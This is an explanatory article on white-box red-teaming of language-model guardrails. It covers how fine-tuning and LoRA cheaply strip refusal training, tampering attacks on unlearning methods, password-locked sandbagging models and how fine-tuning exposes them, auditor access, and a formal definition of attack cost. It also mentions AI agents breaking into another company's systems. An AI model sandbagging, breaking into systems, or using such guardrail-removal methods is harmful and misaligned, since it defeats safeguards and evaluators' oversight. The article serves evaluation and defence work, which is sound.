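# White-box red-teaming of language-model guardrails

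## What guardrails are and who can change a model's weights

White-box red-teaming of guardrails tests whether a language model's protections against misuse still hold when someone alters the model. A language model is the AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a guardrail is anything that keeps it from giving harmful help, for instance with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and search systematically for a system's weaknesses. In a white-box test they can read and change the numbers inside the model, while in a black-box test they can only send inputs and read outputs, so they may miss weaknesses that changing the model would expose.

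The method matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, puts the best of these models less than a year behind the best closed ones. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic examined GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.ai). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model can build complete cyberattacks without human help. Five months earlier, Anthropic had restricted access to one of its own models because of the same ability.

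### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

To continue a text, a language model splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes the lists through a series of processing stages called layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by large tables of numbers, mixes in information from the other tokens, and passes new lists to the next layer. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

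A model's weights are tables of numbers that are set during training and stay the same whatever the user types. Its activations are the lists of numbers that pass between layers, which the model computes afresh for each input. Everything the model has learned is stored in the weights, including its tendency to refuse certain requests. The weight file contains no separate list of forbidden topics, and a developer cannot add a lock to it afterwards.

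Training sets the weights by many small corrections. The developer runs the model on a piece of text and measures how little probability it gave to the token that in fact came next; this measure is the loss. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The full set of these rates is the gradient, and a gradient step moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

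new weight = old weight − step size × rate of change of the loss

If a weight is 0.50, the rate is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the weight becomes 0.48. Pre-training, the first and by far the longest phase of training, repeats this over trillions of tokens of text. Fine-tuning then continues training the model on a much smaller set of examples, chosen to change how it behaves. The arithmetic is the same whatever the examples show, so if fine-tuning on polite refusals has pushed the weights one way, fine-tuning on compliant answers to the same requests pushes them back.

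Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. This takes a lot of memory because the computer has to store a gradient and some running averages for each weight, as well as the weight itself. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines on methods that need less hardware, estimates that full fine-tuning needs roughly ten times the hardware required to run the same model.

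Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, removes most of that expense. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the guess that the change fine-tuning makes to a table of weights is much simpler than the table itself. They left the original table W as it was and added a correction made from two thin tables, B and A, so that a layer that used to turn an input x into Wx now gives

h = Wx + BAx

Training updates only B and A. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Whoever does the training chooses r, the rank. LoRA trains r × (d + k) numbers, whereas full fine-tuning changes all d × k numbers in W.

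A table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million weights. At rank 1, LoRA trains 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 numbers, equal to 0.2% of that total. The share falls as the table grows, because the number of weights rises with the table's area and the LoRA count only with its sides. On GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues could cut the count of trained numbers to as little as 0.01% of the total. The file that recorded the change shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, Thinking Machines counted about 3 million trainable numbers at rank 1.

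To test whether such a small correction is enough, Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on two families of open-weight models, varying the rank from 1 to 512. LoRA learned just as well on small and medium-sized sets of examples. It fell behind when the data held more information than the thin tables could store, and in some runs when each gradient step used a large batch of examples, though both methods did best with smaller batches. LoRA's success on small sets is a problem for guardrails because changing whether a model refuses requires about as little learning as any fine-tuning task. The correction also leaves no trace in use, since anyone can add BA into W and save an ordinary weight file with the same size and speed as the original.

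### Guardrails outside and inside the model

Developers protect a model in two places. They put filters around it. One program checks each request before the model receives it, and another checks the answer before the user sees it. Developers also watch accounts for patterns of misuse and ban the offenders. These outer guardrails run on the developer's servers alongside the model but are not part of it.

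The inner guardrails are the ones that Bengio and colleagues describe as "baked into the model parameters", or weights. The most familiar is refusal training, in which developers fine-tune the model on examples and human ratings that favour declining a harmful request. They often add known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a refusal) so that the model learns to decline those too. Refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in the model. Unlearning tries to remove a body of knowledge, such as the parts of virology most useful to a weapon-maker, from a model that has already learned it. In data filtering, developers remove the dangerous material from the text before training, so the model never learns it.

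Most developers combine the two kinds. For example, according to a news summary, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Someone using the model through Z.ai's own service may encounter all three, but someone who downloads the weights is only certain to encounter the effects of the training.

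On a hosted service, each request goes to the developer's server, where it passes through an input filter, the model and an output filter before the response returns to the user. On a private machine, the user loads the weight file into a program of their own choosing and runs the model without either filter. There is no account for the developer to ban, and no log reaches anyone who might object. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, which is useful to honest businesses that build on the model, but other users can choose not to run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) calls such tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

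The only remaining safeguards are those trained into the weights, and they may be weak. In simulated tests of GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells Claude and competes with Z.ai, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the comparison.

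Inner guardrails remain in a model after it is downloaded, but fine-tuning can weaken or disable them. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also cite experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless material unintentionally led to harmful behaviour.

How much an attacker's edit to the weights has to do depends on the guardrail. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so the edit only has to get the model to reveal it. If thorough data filtering has kept the knowledge out, the attacker has to find it and train the model on it. Unlearning aims to remove knowledge the model already has, but Bengio and colleagues judge that with current methods the removal can fail to last and can damage other abilities.

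### Who can change the weights

Five kinds of people or organisations can have access to a model's weights, and they differ in how much they can do with that access.

| Who | Can read the weights | Can change the weights | Developer's outer guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | Yes | On or off, as the developer chooses |
| An auditor with full access | Yes | Yes, on agreed terms | On or off, by agreement |
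| Anyone who downloads an open-weight model | Yes | Yes, without limit | Absent, unless the user installs them |
| A thief | Yes | Yes, without limit | Absent |
| A customer of a fine-tuning service | No | In part, by supplying examples | Still in place |

Developers always have full access to their models' weights, and some use it to attack their own models. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its staff fine-tuned them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the results with other models. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls this malicious fine-tuning. A developer can also give outside auditors the same access before a release, so that people with less stake in the result can run white-box tests.

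People who download open weights are the largest group, and nearly all of them mean no harm. Open weights let a hospital keep patient data on its own computers, let speakers of a minority language adapt a model that no large company would adapt for them, and let independent researchers study systems they could never afford to train. Bengio and colleagues note that many users will have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is the few who are highly motivated. But their lack of skill is only partly reassuring, because one competent person can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for everyone else to download.

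Closed models present the same problem if their weights are stolen. The weights are valuable because leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a thief would have them without any filters or the legal and commercial pressures on a company. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They also report research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and they expect some remedies, such as securing the hardware supply, to take years. A developer that never intends to publish its weights therefore still has some reason to consider what its model would do if stolen.

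The customer of a fine-tuning service is an in-between case. Some companies let customers adapt a closed model by uploading examples. The company trains the model on its own machines, and the customer uses the altered model through the company's service. OpenAI has offered this for GPT-5. The customer causes the weights to change without ever seeing them, and several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite removed safeguards this way. The company keeps a good deal of control because it can inspect the examples, filter the altered model's answers and close the account.

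### Why nobody can recall a released model

Publishing a model's weights limits the developer's ability to undo a bad release, as two OpenAI models show. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could do so because every copy in use ran on its own service. OpenAI could not do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because it has no way to reach the copies people have downloaded. Casper and colleagues recorded more than 3 million downloads of that model a month from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models.

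*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor and rate-limit usage, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. Once someone downloads the model, the developer can do none of this to that copy. Hugging Face can take down the original page, which hinders casual misuse, but anyone who kept the file can still run it or post it elsewhere. The developer can also publish a safer version, but the people most likely to misuse the model have good reason to keep the old one.

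*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places models on a scale from fully closed to fully open, with a single break at the point where the public can download the weights. A developer can reverse its mistakes before the model crosses that point, but afterwards it must rely entirely on the work it did before release. The guardrails in a published file stay as they were on the day of release, while methods for removing them keep improving and computing gets cheaper. The only thing a developer can still do about this is delay the release. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a time and cited safety, which a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly done before.

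A white-box test before release should measure how much effort it takes to remove a model's guardrails, rather than whether they can be removed. Casper and colleagues take it as settled that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make removal sufficiently burdensome. Some defences do not achieve even that. A November update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed safeguard techniques for open-weight models. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's analysis, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's guardrails at about $1,200, though this figure is second-hand.

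## Choosing between black-box and white-box tests

A tester must be able to change a model to measure how much effort it takes to remove its guardrails. Outside testers of closed models usually can't do this, so they run black-box tests, in which they send prompts and read the answers. Whether this is enough depends on the claim the test has to support. A black-box test is enough for a company that wants to know how its chatbot, filters included, handles a list of harmful requests. But if the company plans to publish a model's weights, it needs to know what the model will do after users change it, which can't be learned by prompting the unchanged model.

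### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access by what a tester can do with it. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access, and adds some internal information to the outputs. The paper also describes "de facto" white-box access, where a tester can run any procedure on the model through the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built the model, and can accompany any of the other types.

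| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers | Whether these prompts draw harmful answers from this system |
| Grey-box | Also read token probabilities or some activations | How likely a harmful answer was, even if it did not appear |
| De facto white-box | Also use gradients, change activations and fine-tune, on the developer's servers | What abilities remain in the weights, and how much effort brings them out |
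| Full white-box | The same, with a copy of the weights | The same, without relying on the developer's tools |
| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code and internal test results | What the model may have learned, and what the developer's tests missed |

Papers define these levels differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for the white-box levels. A reader told that an audit had grey-box access therefore still needs to check whether the auditors could fine-tune the model.

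Charnock and colleagues also count using a "helpful-only" model, a version that the developer has not trained to refuse, as black-box access. Without tampering with anything, a tester can use this version to learn what the model can do, but not how hard it would be for someone else to turn the public version into the helpful-only one.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because the results hold for the system as it behaves in practice and the method works whatever the system's internals. For a hosted model, black-box and white-box tests cover different parts of the protection. A white-box test of the bare weights, for example, would miss a faulty output filter on the hosted service.

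More access also brings diminishing gains in some kinds of audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to carry out three audit tasks and varied their access, data and computing. For detecting lies by four large language models, access to one layer of activations was crucial, and access to more layers added little. For measuring a classifier's bias between two groups, extra queries and computing helped more than extra access. Access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another.

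Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes make up for less access with more data or computation. However, their audits only inspected the models without changing them. An auditor who cannot fine-tune a model has no other way to find out how much fine-tuning its guardrail withstands.

### Why a failed search for harmful prompts proves little

Suppose that h(x) is the harmfulness score of a model's answer to prompt x: a grade from 0 to 1 for how fully and usefully the model answers a harmful request. The model's worst behaviour is the highest score that any prompt can produce. A tester can try only some prompts, so

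highest score among prompts tried ≤ highest score among all prompts

A successful search proves that a problem exists, but a failed search gives only a lower bound on how bad the problem could be. If one prompt scores 0.9, the model's worst behaviour scores at least 0.9. When every prompt scores 0, the bound is 0, which adds no information because 0 is the lowest possible score.

Testers cannot try every possible prompt. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 100,000^20, or 10^100, different 20-token prompts, far more than there are particles in the known universe. Random sampling helps only a little. If a tester draws n prompts at random and the model refuses them all, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in n such prompts would succeed. After 10,000 refusals, that is 0.03%. But attackers search for the rare prompts that work, and once one attacker finds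 such a prompt, others can copy it. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. They add that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the flaw.

Testers can raise the lower bound by searching better. For example, they can use gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to break a refusal. They can also set the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers that carry a prompt's effect to the later layers. A tester who can choose any activations can recreate the effect of any prompt, along with many effects that no prompt could have. The worst result over all activations is therefore at least as bad as the worst result over all prompts. If a perfect search of the activations found nothing harmful, no harmful prompt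 could exist.

Real searches are imperfect, and this argument does not strictly apply to fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the weights. Experiments are needed to determine whether tampering gives a useful estimate of what prompts could do.

### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran that experiment in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They started from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 8 billion weights, and used eight unlearning methods to remove biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. For each method, they saved eight versions of the model at different points in training. They also included one model that other researchers had already published, for a total of 65.

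They measured the hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which the original model got 70% of the questions right and guessing would get 25%. Unlearning that ruins a model is easy, so they also measured general ability, using a weighted average of three other tests. A test of long written answers counted for half, because it alone measures fluency, and two multiple-choice exams counted for a quarter each. They combined the results in one number:

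unlearning score = (fall in hazardous-biology accuracy − fall in general ability) ÷ (original hazardous-biology accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

The original model scores 0. A model that can only guess at the hazardous questions but keeps all its general ability scores 1. Representation rerouting cut accuracy on those questions from 0.70 to 0.26, a fall of 0.44, and reduced general ability by about 0.01. Its score is therefore (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ (0.70 − 0.25), or 0.96. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, cut accuracy by almost as much, 0.42, but it also reduced general ability by 0.38, so it scores only 0.09.

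Five of the eleven attacks changed only the input, but not all five were black-box attacks. Two used gradients to choose the words, and calculating gradients requires white-box access. Of the other three, one used token probabilities, one had a second language model write the prompt, and one used a prompt written by a person. The remaining six attacks changed the model itself. Two altered its activations, one set its least important weights to zero (pruning), and three fine-tuned it, including one that used only harmless text.

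The table gives the best version from each method, with accuracy on the hazardous-biology test in per cent.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting: sends activations for hazardous text in unrelated directions | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
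| ELM: trains the model to imitate one without the knowledge | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| PB&J: removes selected directions from the activations | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 |
| RMU: disturbs activations on hazardous text | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise: makes those activations resemble random noise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
| RMU + LAT: RMU with attacks on the activations during training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.73 |
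| GradDiff: raises the loss on hazardous text | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.17 |
| TAR: trains against simulated fine-tuning | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |

Representation rerouting resisted input attacks much better than tampering attacks. The best of the five input attacks raised accuracy by only two points, to about the level of guessing, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%, four points short of the original model. Testing with input attacks alone would have made the method look almost completely successful, even though the knowledge was still in the weights. TAR was the most resistant method, with accuracy reaching only 36%, but Che and colleagues give it little credit for this because its models often could not write fluent text.

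Tampering also took little compute. Developing a fine-tuning attack took between 1 and 16 forward and backward passes, while the most compute-intensive input attack took up to 25,600 forward passes. (According to the main text, every fine-tuning run stayed within 16 gradient steps, but an appendix lists some of 25 and 50.) A single gradient step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

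Che and colleagues then examined how well a model's results on one attack predict its results on another. They made a table of how far each of the 11 attacks had raised the accuracy of each of the 65 models, giving more weight to models with higher unlearning scores. They then used principal component analysis, a method that looks for a few patterns that together reproduce most of a table. Three components explained 89% of the variation, whereas attacks on unrelated weaknesses would have needed many more. The attacks seem to exploit related weaknesses, so a model's results on a few of them largely predict its results on the rest.

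The most useful finding for a tester is that, on 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks. Both fine-tuning attacks aimed to bring the knowledge back, one with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning. To check this result against less familiar attacks, the team used private ones from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Only team members affiliated with the institute knew how these attacks worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat them on 60 of the 65 models.

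### Using tampering tests to judge a closed model

These results make tampering tests relevant even to a model whose weights will stay on the developer's servers. Users of such a model can only write prompts, but in the months after release they will find prompts that no tester thought of. Fine-tuning the model before release gives the developer a rough upper bound on what those prompts might achieve. Che and colleagues compare this to designing buildings to bear several times the expected load.

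If fine-tuning recovers almost none of the dangerous ability from a model that can still write and reason well, the developer can be much more confident that the ability is absent than after a failed search for prompts. If fine-tuning recovers a lot, the ability is present, though it may be unreachable by any prompt. With representation rerouting, the best input attack and the best tampering attack differed by 38 points. A developer could still reasonably host such a model, but would need filters and monitoring to make up for the weak inner guardrail. The result should worry anyone who plans to publish the weights or doubts that the company can protect them from theft.

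Tampering results also help predict rare, severe failures, which matter most for a guardrail. Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict the worst that an input attack could do to a model. Including tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes from 0.77 to 0.83. Tampering results did not consistently improve predictions of the average input attack, because input attacks already predicted one another well.

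However, the upper limit estimated by fine-tuning can be too low. In a smaller experiment on nine variants of the same base model, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning beat the best of the five input attacks on eight. The exception was a model that its maker had already trained to comply with everything. But fine-tuning did not generally beat Cascade, a private multi-turn attack by the company Haize Labs. A developer who treats a fine-tuning result as a firm upper limit could therefore underestimate what a skilled and patient user can do.

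### Fine-tuning as a check for hidden ability

A model that does badly on a test of dangerous ability may lack the ability or just fail to show it. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model conceals what it can do. Shallow unlearning could also hide an ability by accident, or a developer could hide it to pass a safety test. Answers alone may not distinguish a weak model from a strong one that imitates it, but fine-tuning can help tell them apart. If training on a few examples greatly improves the model's performance, it probably had the ability already, since it could not have learned much from so few.

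In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a red team of researchers prepared five models and trained two of them to sandbag, which meant doing worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had to find those two. In the first phase, the blue team could read answers, write prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. After 160 hours of work, it classified only one of the five correctly. It found one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly flagged the remaining three. In the second phase, it could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly.

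Despite the result of two out of five, training on one correct worked answer from the test in question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The blue team still struggled because the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so a jump in performance did not prove that a model had been holding back. This ambiguity matters less for someone testing a guardrail, because if one example makes a model much better at a dangerous task, an attacker can use it too, whether it uncovered an old ability or taught a new one.

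To remove sandbagging, the training has to match the task. Training the models to refuse less did not work, and neither did training them on other tests where they already performed normally. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that come to underperform in some other way. Both of their sandbagging models were built from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

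Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) later tested a larger set of models in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They used eleven password-locked models from three families, with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights. Their method doesn't change the weights, but sets one component of the activations to roughly its value in an honest reference. This recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between sandbagging and honest performance, about as much as fine-tuning did. Adding a fixed offset to the activations often failed, because the lock opened only past a certain threshold.

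Le and colleagues found the right component with grade-school science questions and then used it to bring out hazardous knowledge that the model was withholding. A tester could therefore run part of the check without handling dangerous material. But the right component differed depending on whether the model had learned to underperform through prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and a tester may not know which method was used.

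### Objections to tampering tests

All 65 models in the unlearning study and the nine in the refusal experiment descend from one 8-billion-weight model released in 2024. Leading models are now far larger, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently. Later work partly addresses this limitation. Le and colleagues found that fine-tuning restored hidden abilities in three families of models, and *TamperBench* (2026) gives testers a common set of attacks and grading methods for comparing models. It is now well established that fine-tuning can undo guardrails, but the finding that it matches or beats the best prompt is much less certain because it rests mainly on this one base model. Developers who want to rely on that finding should repeat the comparison on their own models.

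Tampering and prompting also may not exploit the same weaknesses. The success rates of the input attacks correlated strongly with one another (0.78 to 0.97), but those of the tampering attacks correlated less well, both with one another and with those of the input attacks. Success at restoring answers on WMDP-Bio also predicted little about how the models did on a different test of dual-use biology from the UK AI Security Institute. Fine-tuning can therefore give a rough estimate of how much dangerous ability a prompt could release on the same task, but the estimate may not carry over to another task, and it does not show which prompts would work or why. Testers need input attacks as well, especially if they want to fix the weaknesses that users will encounter.

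A practical objection to white-box tests is that a test every model fails cannot rank the models. After the best tampering attack, seven of the eight unlearning methods in the table ended up between 57% and 71%, and the one that did better had badly damaged the model. On a pass-or-fail test, a developer who had worked hard on a guardrail would get the same result as one who had done nothing.

But the models do differ in how much work the attacker has to do. A single gradient step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the methods but not for the other two, and one of those may have withstood ten steps or a thousand. A pass-or-fail test would miss such differences, but testers can capture them by recording the least effort needed to produce a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable.

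### What access outside auditors have in 2026

Anyone can run all of these tests on an open-weight model once it is released. Before then, and for closed models at any time, auditors depend on the access the developer allows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access is often black-box only, with grey-box and white-box access "highly limited". Auditors also have little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had about a week with each of two 2025 Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

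Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving auditors deeper access. An auditor who can fine-tune a model may create a dangerous version of it, and leaked details of how the auditor removed the safeguards would help an attacker. Token probabilities can reveal trade secrets about a model's design. Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024 that auditors work through restricted interfaces or in secure rooms on the developer's premises, under confidentiality rules like those that bind financial auditors. They pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear facilities. The EU code asks only for "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access corresponds to the code's category of best practice, grey-box access to state of the art, and white-box access to more innovative methods.

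In 2026 some auditors got more access to AI companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, but decided which non-public information METR could disclose. Later that year, after AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

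In September, after details of that attack came out, Anthropic promised to host outside evaluators and give them the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Depending on the project, OpenAI offers source code, training data, monitoring records and saved versions of models from different points in training.

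Critics said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that this fell well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

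Publication is another point of dispute. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they are concerned about trade secrets. Under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

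*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Anyone commissioning such an audit will need to decide whether the auditors may fine-tune the model, because even good access can exclude fine-tuning. OpenAI's four assessors are to study whether its models work against their developers, how training shapes the models' behaviour, and how well its tests and monitors catch problems. Under the plans announced so far, none of them is assigned to measure how much tampering a guardrail can withstand.

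## Defining attack cost and why a defender needs it

For an auditor who is allowed to fine-tune a model, the most useful quantity to measure is the attack cost, the least effort that a successful attack takes. To define it exactly, the auditor has to specify what counts as an attack, what counts as effort, how harmful the altered model's answers must be, and how much general ability the model may lose.

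### The cheapest attack that works

Let M be the released model and let a be an attack, meaning any procedure that turns M into an altered model. E(a) is the effort the attack takes. H(a) is the altered model's average harmfulness score over a set of test requests, and L(a) is the general ability it has lost compared with M. The tester chooses a harmfulness threshold h and a utility limit u in advance. Then

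attack cost of M = the smallest E(a) among all attacks with H(a) ≥ h and L(a) ≤ u

If no attack meets both conditions, the attack cost is infinite.

As a made-up example, suppose only four attacks on a model exist, and the tester has set h to 0.8 and u to 5 points.

| Attack | Effort | Harmfulness score | Ability lost | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 | 0.50 | 1 point | No, the answers are too weak |
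| B | $60 | 0.90 | 12 points | No, the model is too damaged |
| C | $90 | 0.85 | 3 points | Yes |
| D | $400 | 0.95 | 1 point | Yes |

The attack cost is $90 with a 5-point limit on loss. Allowing a loss of 12 points would lower it to $60, and keeping the 5-point limit but requiring a score of 0.9 would raise it to $400. An attack cost therefore means very little without the loss limit and the required score.

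Attack costs are worth comparing only between models that were about equally useful at release. The utility limit keeps testers from counting an attack as a success if it ruins the model, but it does not stop a developer from raising the attack cost by ruining the model before release. A model with random weights, for example, has an enormous attack cost because the attacker would have to train it from scratch.

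Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a version of the definition for fine-tuning. It is the smallest number of gradient steps that any attack in a stated family needs to bring the model's loss on the attacker's examples down to a set level. The definition can also limit how much utility the model may lose. Loss is easier to compute than a harmfulness score, but a low loss only shows that the model has learned the attacker's examples. It doesn't show whether the model's answers would help anyone. The count starts after any preparatory change to the weights, so a tester who wants a total in money has to add the price of that preparation.

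### Why a measured attack cost can only fall

Testers never try all attacks. The smallest value in part of a list is at least as large as the smallest value in the whole list, so

attack cost ≤ least effort among the successful attacks tried

Each successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on attack cost. If nobody had thought of attack C, the tester would have reported $400. If someone finds a $10 attack next year, the attack cost was at most $10 all along. For a fixed model, unit and pair of settings, new attacks can lower the published bound but never raise it. If every attack in a test fails, the test gives no bound, because it rules out only the attacks the testers ran.

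Rosati and colleagues show how little effort it can take to lower a bound. They fine-tuned two versions of a 6.9-billion-weight model on hazardous-biology questions. Only one version's developers had filtered dangerous material out of its training text. The filtered model took a median of 150 steps to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions, compared with 125 for the unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues then changed the filtered model's weights in a way that left its answers the same and required no training or data. After that change, it also needed only 125 steps. They ran each attack three times and for at most 293 steps, so the result is little evidence of how well filtering withstands much longer attacks.

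The list of attacks also has to cover different kinds of tampering. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes defences designed specifically against fine-tuning as brittle even to simple variations of it. An attacker can also edit the weights without fine-tuning. A tester who has run only one kind of attack should report the result as the cost of that kind.

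An upper bound can prove that a guardrail is weak, but proving that it is strong takes a lower bound, which guarantees that no attack in some family succeeds with less effort. Such guarantees are hard to get. Rosati and colleagues proved that removing all information about a task from a model is not enough to provide one, using a small mathematical example in which a single gradient step restored the ability.

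### What a defender can do with the number

Suppose a developer adds a new defence and the lowest known attack cost rises from $50 to $5,000. The defence may have made attacks a hundred times more expensive, or the testers' attacks may have suited the old design and nobody has yet looked for ones that suit the new design. To tell these apart, the testers have to search for attacks made for the new defence, and the developer has to report how hard they searched along with the cost.

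This failure is common in the neighbouring field of prompt attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which attackers adapted to each of 12 recent defences and got past them more than 90% of the time. The original reports on those defences had put the failure rate near zero.

Two defences can be compared only if their testers used the same unit, settings and attacks, which they rarely do. *TamperBench* describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", in which studies of tamper resistance differ in their attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. Even if two such studies are accurate, a reader cannot tell from them which defence is better.

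Knowing the attack cost also helps a defender judge which attackers a guardrail deters. An attacker will give up if the cost is more than they can afford or more than the result is worth to them. A cost of $5,000 might put off a curious teenager, but it would not stop a criminal group that expects to make $100,000. Because the measured cost is an upper bound, it can prove that a guardrail fails to stop an attacker with a given budget, but it can't prove that the guardrail stops anyone with less. For example, a measured cost of $5,000 doesn't rule out a successful attack by someone with $50, since there may be a cheaper method that the test didn't find.

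### From military ciphers to self-destructing models

The idea of attack cost comes from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out rules for military ciphers, including that a system must stay secure even if the enemy knows its design but not the key. Cryptographers then came to judge a system by its work factor, the amount of computation an attacker needs to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues draw on both ideas and argue that a defender should aim to make attacks too resource-intensive for realistic attackers, since perfect robustness is unachievable.

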